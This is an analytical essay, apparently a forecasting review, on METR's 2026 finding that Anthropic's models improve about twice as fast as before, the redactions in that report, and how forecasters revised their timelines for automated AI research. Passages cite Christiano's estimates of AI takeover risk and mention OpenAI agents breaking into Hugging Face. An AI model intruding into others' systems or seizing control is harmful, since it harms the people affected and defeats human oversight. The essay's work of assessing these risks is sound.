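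Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration was the company catching up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a valid claim that public models show a step at Mythos and no other change of rate. He was always skeptical of that claim, however, and thinks Anthropic's unreleased models now refute it. Public evidence up to September fits a one-off step better than a lasting change of pace.

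### Tests that models can train for

All these measures favour tasks that a computer can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Companies also put more effort into coding than into any other skill. Scores could therefore accelerate because training has come to resemble the tests more closely, while research abilities that are harder to check keep improving at the same pace.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other ways METR's tasks are easier than real work, most of which METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other agents, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. He also criticises the human times because they come from a small group that he considers a biased sample of METR's peers. If this group is slower than experts in the field by a constant factor, every horizon is too long but the doubling time is still right. A change in how closely developers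 train models for the tests would distort the doubling time.

METR revised its suite in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

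These results show a gap at one moment, so they can't show whether it is closing. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting and regrets that nobody has a common scale for both kinds of work. Repeating METR's judgement tasks on each new generation of models would at least show whether the failures are becoming rarer.

Revenue is harder to inflate by training for a test, and Todd calls it his favourite benchmark. By his figures, the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026. The price of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. Both are signs that demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips. But sales can take off when a product becomes reliable enough to use, even if research goes no faster. The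 combined growth rate also rises as Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, becomes a larger part of the total, even if no company's own growth speeds up.

### What a decisive public break would look like

Epoch's index is the best candidate for a test because it covers many companies and can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate. The figure of 4.5 points per doubling gives a rough idea of how large a change to look for. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds about 10 points a year, and if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, software adds about 7. The total of 17 is slightly above the observed pace, so the rule is approximate.

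The table adds different changes to a pace of 15 points a year. The last column assumes eight relevant releases a year, scores that scatter by two points around the trend, and an old rate that everyone agrees on. A change again counts as visible once it reaches twice its standard error.

| What changes | New pace, points a year | Months until visible |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves 1.5 times as fast | about 19 | 15 |
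| Software improves twice as fast | about 22 | 9 |
| Software improves three times as fast | about 29 | 6 |
| Compute grows 25-fold a year, software as before | about 25 | 7 |

A doubling of software progress would raise the index by about 22 points a year, and it would take most of a year to detect. Anthropic's best models improved at a rate of 23 points a year for about seven months, which is long enough to take seriously, but one large model could explain it. To rule that out, the pace would have to hold for at least a year and through at least two generations after the largest new model. The 2024 speedup meets that test, since the faster pace has lasted two years and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released record-setting models.

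A feedback loop might start inside one company, so waiting for all of them to speed up would be a mistake. The right sample is every release from that company, compared with its own earlier models of similar size and with its competitors' models. The comparison with competitors shows whether the company is only catching up. If Sonnet-sized models began to gain 22 points a year along with the largest ones, size would no longer be a good explanation for the faster gains.

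Even then, the explanation in the last row of the table would remain possible unless the company disclosed its training compute. Outsiders could attribute a break to software only if compute had grown no faster than before and the break appeared on new tests that the company had not trained for. The evidence would favour a software intelligence explosion over another improvement like reasoning models only if the pace then kept rising, for example from 15 points a year to 22 and then to 30, without a new training method to account for each step.

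## METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic

For the assessment it published on 5 November 2026, METR had data on how much compute went into each Anthropic model and how good the company's unreleased models are. Outsiders trying to explain why Anthropic's scores have risen faster have neither. The assessment is therefore the best evidence so far that progress has sped up inside a leading laboratory, although readers cannot check much of what supports it.

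### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over that period. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and graded answers. METR also saw records of training compute and of past efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning. The list of data that Zvi reproduces includes headcount, which employees were behind which advances, spending on AI agents, code counts and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones.

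Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration also collected data, did analysis and gave METR feedback. METR could hardly have understood the records without their help, but any blind spots they had could have carried over into its conclusions.

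In exchange for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR writes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

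Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Zvi would have liked fewer redactions and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

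Zvi also thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. So readers cannot assume that all of it supports faster progress.

METR's dependence on the laboratories is another reason for caution. It takes donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it needs the companies' permission to do this work and uses free tokens from them. Anthropic supplied tokens for this assessment, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR's record suggests that this dependence has not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found the evidence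 inadequate and noticed that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. A more serious problem is that Anthropic chose which evidence the public could see, so even a completely independent METR could not show readers why it reached its conclusions.

### How much faster the scores rose

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

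That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is spread. When a new model solves tasks that earlier models failed, its gain is small if those tasks are only slightly harder than the ones before, and large if they are much harder. The scores alone do not fully settle which is true. When METR changed this assumption, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

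| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of METR's team | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise them) |

The last row is METR's main conclusion. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it draws on both the index and the hidden evidence. Not everyone on the team agreed with it.

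METR restricts the conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the conclusion may not apply to messier work, and METR's new tests in November found models weak at tasks that need judgement. The restriction matters a lot for predicting how quickly AI will become useful across the economy, but less for a software feedback loop, which according to Cunningham and colleagues needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms. METR also notes that the index can understate AI's effect on real work, which has sometimes grown faster than the index.

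### Whether the baseline was too low

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could understate its acceleration.

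Epoch's public scores give some support to the first explanation. Anthropic's best public models gained about 11 points a year before November 2025 and about 23 afterward, a 2.1-fold increase. The best models across all companies had been gaining about 15 points a year before then. If Anthropic had kept up with them, its later pace would be 1.5 times its earlier one, close to METR's 1.4. A slow start could therefore account for about half of the apparent speed-up, though each of these rates could be wrong by five points a year. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

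A slow start would also matter for Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, because the policy compares current progress with the company's fastest extended period without much help from AI. Progress that is 1.9 times as fast as in an unusually slow period could be well below twice as fast as in a faster one.

In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, forecastingaifutures suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index relative to Epoch's. METR's second explanation assumes the opposite, that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals. Once Anthropic releases the newest models, Epoch can score them independently, and a large gap between the two indexes would show that Anthropic's index inflates its models' scores.

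### What the unreleased models add

Before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists them as Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, in August or September; and Model 4, in September or October. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

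The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The new models matter more because they help distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Up to September, the public scores looked like a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview came out. After a single jump, later models should have returned to the old rate of improvement, but Brinsa reports that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible. The faster pace has now held for about a year, and three more models have followed Mythos, though it is unclear from their codenames whether they are full generations or smaller updates.

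METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Laboratories use models internally before they release them, so mixing internal and public dates can distort the measured pace of progress. Suppose a company gains 20 points between two models released a year apart. If an analyst dates the first model by its public release and the second by its first internal use, three months before its release, the gap shrinks to nine months and the pace looks a third faster than it was.

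Anthropic's internal models may also explain why its staff report larger gains than outsiders would expect from public models. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included and that companies run their models with far more compute than the public can.

### What caused the speed-up

METR had thought a marked speed-up would be surprising. Improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have had to grow a great deal to produce one. After looking at the records, METR says it is confident that Anthropic had not begun to scale up its training runs faster than before, which would have been an obvious explanation.

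This finding changes how outsiders can interpret the Mythos jump. forecastingaifutures had suspected that Anthropic's training compute was above its trend, because leaks described Mythos as part of a new and larger class of models, but could not find reliable compute estimates. However, frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so a model five times the size of one from a year earlier could be on trend. Model size may still explain why progress jumped in April, but unless METR misread the records, it cannot explain why Anthropic's average pace over the year was so much higher than before.

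Several other causes remained, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, but that AI's share has since grown to about 80%. It describes this as a guess with substantial uncertainty, and outsiders cannot see some of the evidence it used to compare the explanations.

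Taken literally, 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and all other factors together would have made it 1.1 or 1.2 times as fast. If the true acceleration were 1.4-fold, the same share would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high because it leaves out experiment compute. METR's finding on training compute does not cover the chips that researchers use to test their ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them proportionally more of those chips. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, to conclude that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, and adds that this conclusion does not depend on the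 particular formula.

Given the exponents, labour contributes 55% of the gain if labour and research compute grow at the same rate. METR credits four-fifths of the acceleration to AI, and applying the 55% to that lowers the share to roughly 44%.

METR could reply that the extra chips would not have been worth buying if AI had not given researchers so many more ideas to test, so AI caused that part of the gain too. This is reasonable for a company asking whether AI has changed its pace. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips, so the gain from extra experiment compute has to be subtracted when testing for one. Anthropic's spending on research, training and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so its experiment compute could have risen a lot. But that figure combines experiments with training, and there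 are no earlier figures to compare it with.

### Why a twelvefold gain in a poll counts for little

In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

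The formula Tadepalli uses allows a rough check on the polls. The next table shows how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI to speed up overall progress by a given amount, assuming, as Davidson and Houlden do, that half of past progress came from software.

| Overall pace due to AI | Pace of software required | Uplift required if experiment compute stays on its old trend | Uplift required if experiment compute grows in step with uplift |
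|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 7.4 | 3 |

A true uplift of 12 would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast even with no extra experiment compute. METR's main analysis found a speedup of only 1.9 from all causes, so either the staff are overestimating their gains or other limits are stricter than the formula assumes. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, which came from Anthropic's code counts earlier in the year, would explain a pace of 1.7 only if experiment compute had also grown about 2.5 times above its trend. Without the extra compute, the same uplift would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

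METR's finding and Kwa's lower estimate of uplift can therefore both be right if Tadepalli is right about compute. If he is wrong, METR's figures imply that the staff became about five times as productive, which is more than Kwa's calculation supports but well below what they reported in October.

### What METR says about the next year

METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

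Readers can check this part of the report least because, as Zvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked for each one or what changed its mind. Anthropic understandably wants to keep this material private, since knowing what isn't holding the company back would help its competitors. But skeptics would also learn from it whether their main objection has failed.

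METR's conclusion, even if correct, covers only whether something will stop Anthropic from making progress in the coming year, when Anthropic expects to keep adding chips. Ho and Whitfill warned about what would happen if AI labour multiplied while experiment compute stayed the same. A company can avoid bottlenecks by continuing to buy chips, so the finding is weaker evidence against their warning than against skeptics who expected a shortage of data or compute to slow the laboratories by now.

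### How Anthropic described its own pace

Anthropic's published statements during 2026 moved gradually towards METR's figure.

| When | Where | What Anthropic said about its pace |
|---|---|---|
| April | Statement on Mythos Preview | "Well short of" an AI-driven doubling of progress |
| August | Public risk report | Research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2 |
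| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| November | Prospectus | May "imminently" reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration |

The figures cover different models and do not all measure the same thing, so they do not show that Anthropic's progress sped up from 1.5 to 1.7 times between September and November.

The two August versions show why private access was useful. The public report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but less confidently than before, partly because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".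 METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in that version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The risk report is meant to tell outsiders how close Anthropic is to a threshold it set itself, but "less than 2" would have led readers of the public version to think the company was further from a doubling than its staff thought it was. The phrase was literally true of the estimate, and a company that thinks its figure is probably too high has some reason to round down. The report also covered events only up to 15 July. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. He adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing Anthropic, could have asked for an external review of the report but had not.

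In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was part of its assessment, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be reached before the danger is high. METR had also criticised the February report for ignoring the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, and by the autumn METR thought this was happening.

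McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. The prospectus wording is weaker evidence than it may look, because companies selling shares have a legal incentive to warn investors early about anything that might happen. Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold relies on METR's report, and the slow baseline leaves room to doubt that progress has doubled by the policy's standard.

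### One company, and one of the three claims

METR studied only Anthropic, and public scores for the whole industry show no comparable change of pace. Rivals may have faster unreleased models, or Anthropic may have started unusually slowly or used its models unusually heavily. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the restricted access, the range of 1.1 to 2.9 and the lower figure of 1.4, but still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, since even 1.4 would be a large change in one year for a company that scaled its training runs no faster.

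The finding supports the claim that AI is already speeding up AI research, and suggests that the effect is larger than public scores had shown. It is weak evidence about whether full automation would bring a large jump, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and seldom contributes entirely on its own. They also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, so this could change soon.

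METR's evidence does not yet show a self-sustaining loop. Such a loop would make the pace of progress keep rising, and a single ratio between the rates before and after October 2025 cannot show whether it is still rising. However, METR says that some growth rates appear to have increased further in recent months and that it may be giving those signs too little weight. Anthropic's chip supply also grew throughout the period, so nobody has yet seen how its software would progress with a fixed supply.

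The Slack polls offer a very rough measure of the loop's strength. If staff exaggerate their productivity by the same factor in each poll, the exaggeration cancels when the polls are compared, leaving a doubling between Mythos 5 and the October model. Suppose the polls were about four months apart and Anthropic's models kept gaining 23 points a year on Epoch's index. The models would have gained about eight points, so research productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. This matches the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues and is below the 15% they calculate a self-sustaining loop would need.

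## Who changed their forecasts after the METR report and who did not

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Over the next three weeks several forecasters predicted earlier dates for very powerful AI, while others read the same redacted report and kept their dates unchanged.

Many of these forecasts use two milestones from the AI Futures Project. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Some skeptics accept that SAR may come soon but doubt that TED-AI would quickly follow.

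### The AI Futures Project returns to 2027

Kokotajlo's group had already moved its dates both later and earlier since publishing AI 2027. One update moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, at that point gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

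Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason. They calculated from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

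They used several methods to estimate the new date.

| Method | Forecast for SAR | Does the method include further acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI does | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend the rising gain in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Yes |
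| Keep only runs of their model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 | Yes |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Yes, it assumes a software-only runaway |

Three of the methods give dates in 2027 or 2028 without assuming any further acceleration, so the forecast does not depend entirely on runaway acceleration. But the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use Anthropic's data.

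The February 2027 date is also based on the 1.7-fold starting speed-up, whereas METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3-fold. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, its forecast moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than the model usually produces.

If a model gave a result less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but could not reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

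### Cotra's extrapolation, step by step

Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. The day after it came out, she called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She thought that it pointed naively to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI 2027 team. Her argument has four steps:

1. AI capability depends on training compute and on software. If AI doubles the overall pace without faster growth in compute, software must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
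2. Software progress also needs experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that the uplift needed today may be about 10 times.
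4. Better models will speed up researchers even more, which will bring the next models sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

For Cotra, a tenfold uplift is equivalent to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. She stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Her estimate assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend, and would be lower if it had grown faster.

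The first three steps estimate what must already have happened, so only the last one predicts a rising pace. Step three makes that prediction harder to meet. If the uplift stayed at ten, progress would slow down again, so AI's contribution has to grow faster than good ideas become harder to find. That is close to requiring returns to research above 1, except that Anthropic can also add chips.

*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026), a short primer, states the assumption that a twofold speed-up this year may become fourfold, then eightfold. The next table shows how much depends on it. Each step is two years of progress at the old rate, about what METR thinks Anthropic achieved in the past year. The step length and the alternative paths are illustrative.

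| What happens to the pace | Pace over the next three steps | Months to make six years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 2, 2, 2 | 36 |
| Each increase is half the size of the last | 2.5, 2.75, 2.9 | 27 |
| It grows by half at each step | 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 17 |
| It doubles at each step | 4, 8, 16 | 10.5 |

If the pace kept doubling, all the later steps together would take only another month and a half, so the calculated progress would become infinite within a year. Every row starts from the same doubling, so we cannot use METR's estimate to determine which row is right.

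A tenfold uplift would not settle the question either. If the entire gain had come during a year in which Anthropic's models rose 23 points on Epoch's index, research productivity would have grown by 10% to 11% per point, below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate for a self-sustaining loop. Lifland and colleagues argue that the gain per point must have been increasing recently, which could put the latest models above the threshold.

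Linch sees no strong reason to think that research will not speed up further. This view relies on METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. Linch also argues that a one-time doubling would be enough to bring AI that surpasses people in every cognitive domain as early as 2028 or 2029. Readers who reject step four can therefore still arrive at a short timeline, but they would have to argue instead that the current trend will continue and that benchmark progress carries over to other work.

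### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models on human feedback, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself when he gave three Hinton Lectures in November. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He added that nobody has a quantitative model to support such numbers.

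Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel's summary of another estimate, a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year.

METR's report was only part of Christiano's case. He described the previous three to six months, a period that began well before November, as extremely alarming. He also drew on the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He had published little in recent years, so it is hard to say how far his forecast dates had moved. Zvi thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

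Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, also has a short timeline. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers soon, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Salvaggio attributes such forecasts to METR's report combined with a belief in recursive self-improvement. Patel's forecast allows for a few years between AI mastering research and mastering every other field, which makes him more cautious than the AI Futures Project.

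### Those who did not move, and one who moved back

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil says their main disagreement is over the software-only singularity. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher figure, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

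He can accept METR's finding without contradicting himself, because his question is whether better AI could produce something like ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of compute, and Anthropic's pool was growing. Kokotajlo was also less certain than the headline of his group's update made him sound. He called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and said it might take until 2028 or 2029.

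Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, moved in the other direction. Earlier in the month he had largely confirmed METR's findings in an explainer, but he became less comfortable with that position, partly because of the role of experiment compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling that compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI.

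The other main reason was the size of the uplift. In his explainer, Tadepalli had used a sevenfold uplift to explain a 1.6-fold speed-up. He later worked out that if the uplift were that large, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best models. He doubts that its staff would agree. He calculates that answers to OpenAI's survey about giving up staff or compute imply only about a 1.3-fold uplift, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

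That comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, because OpenAI asked about keeping its newest models instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher than 1.3, though not by that much. His objection therefore counts strongly against sevenfold or tenfold gains and less strongly against twofold or threefold gains.

He also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models, which would be surprising if better internal AI gave the leaders a compounding advantage. This is weak evidence at most, since a public model may lag far behind an internal one. More important for the forecasts, he notes that METR studied AI research and that its results give no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. Someone who thinks progress will stall outside AI research, perhaps for lack of data, therefore has no reason to change that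 view.

Naam did not dispute that Anthropic had accelerated. He cited an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration but leave open how much came from AI. He called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and based his argument on the gap between the forecasts and OpenAI's and Google's records of real tasks.

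Greenblatt had estimated a much smaller gap earlier in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap did not seem to be growing rapidly. Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI is for 80% success, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

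Salvaggio makes the more basic objection that the rising scores come from training on problems with checkable answers, and so do not show progress in the other abilities a system would need to improve itself. He adds that agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas. He cites the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues in support.

Salvaggio's argument applies more to full automation than to what METR measured. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people. Those people can supply the judgement and variety that the agents lack. The argument gives a reason to doubt that the pace will keep rising once people are no longer involved, but little reason to doubt that it has already risen.

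Other critics objected that the report lacked evidence. Mother Jones quotes an unnamed skeptic of intelligence explosions who wrote that it "is missing too much". Cotra similarly said that the wider debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

Popular accounts also missed a distinction that matters to the skeptics. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says METR ruled out more computing power as the explanation, but METR ruled out only faster scaling of training compute.

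### Whether people should have moved earlier

Zvi agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but thinks many people were "fixing their failure to update previously". He asks what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own pace. He worries that some updated too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nobody had come close to SAR by the end of 2028.

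The dates partly support him. Anthropic's own published figure had already reached 1.7 times, so METR's 1.9 added little. But Anthropic was about to sell shares and had an interest in seeming ahead, which made an outside check valuable. METR also added a judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up.

Tadepalli calls the updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Later in November, OpenAI published richer data and found only a small increase in its own pace, on a metric similar to METR's. Mother Jones reports that this strengthened the critics' case against a runaway. Someone who moved a forecast by a year because of one company's index should presumably have moved it back a little after OpenAI's result. But companies can progress at different speeds, and the faster one may matter more to a forecast of when the first SAR arrives.

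### Reactions compared with earlier tests

Greenblatt had said most clearly in advance what would change his forecast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines, and he complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey behind its claim. He had reportedly expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Earlier, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

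METR's estimate is well above what he expected, but whether it meets his condition depends on how much experiment compute grew. Cotra thanks him for help with her modelling, but this does not show whether he accepts her extrapolation or has changed his own dates.

| Person | Test or marker stated earlier | What November added | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI helps a laboratory make three years of software progress in under 18 months | About two years of overall progress in one, mostly because of AI | Probably met, though his baseline was 2020 to 2023 |
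| Greenblatt | A real fourfold productivity gain | An implied gain of 2.4 to 4.9 | Undecided without figures for experiment compute |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Coding uplift and revenue, as ways to date automated coding | A new estimate of overall acceleration | The main reason for moving was a different measure |
| Cotra | Whether AI could keep research going without people, and whether removing people would help | AI mostly assists people | Neither stage shown |
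| Naam | A feedback loop 5 to 10 times stronger than today's | No published measure of the loop | Not possible |

Davidson had meant his test only as a warning, which fits his view in November that the question could still go either way.

The AI Futures Project's change is harder to judge against its earlier markers. Its November list of methods keeps self-reported labour uplift, which gives the latest date, but omits revenue. Meanwhile, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue growth can slow while research speeds up, but the Project had just adopted revenue as a way of dating automation, so it should explain what revenue now implies.

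Christiano, Patel, Erdil, Salvaggio and the unnamed skeptic gave opinions or probabilities without an earlier threshold to compare them to. Erdil, however, made predictions that people can check within a year. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.
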